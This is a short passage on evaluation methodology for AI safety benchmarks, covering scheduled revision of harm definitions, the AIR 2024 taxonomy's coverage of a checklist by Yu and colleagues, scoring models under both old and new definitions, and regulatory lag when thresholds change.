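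Definitions of harm need a review on a fixed date, or sooner after any serious incident that the existing list did not cover. Yu and colleagues rate regular updates as medium effort and involving affected communities as high effort, since involving them requires continuing contact with people outside the research team. AIR 2024's makers expected to revise its categories, but even they had no established way to collect suggestions from the community. AIR 2024 fully met only seven of the 37 items on Yu and colleagues' checklist and partly met another 15.

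Fixing the date for revising a definition in advance makes it harder for a company to change the definition just because a new model has failed the test. When the definition changes, the team should score the same models' answers under both versions for at least one round. This roughly doubles the marking but shows how much of any change in the scores comes from the definition. A government that has written the old threshold into its rules would also need time to set a new one, so the old score may have to stay in use for a while after experts stop trusting it.
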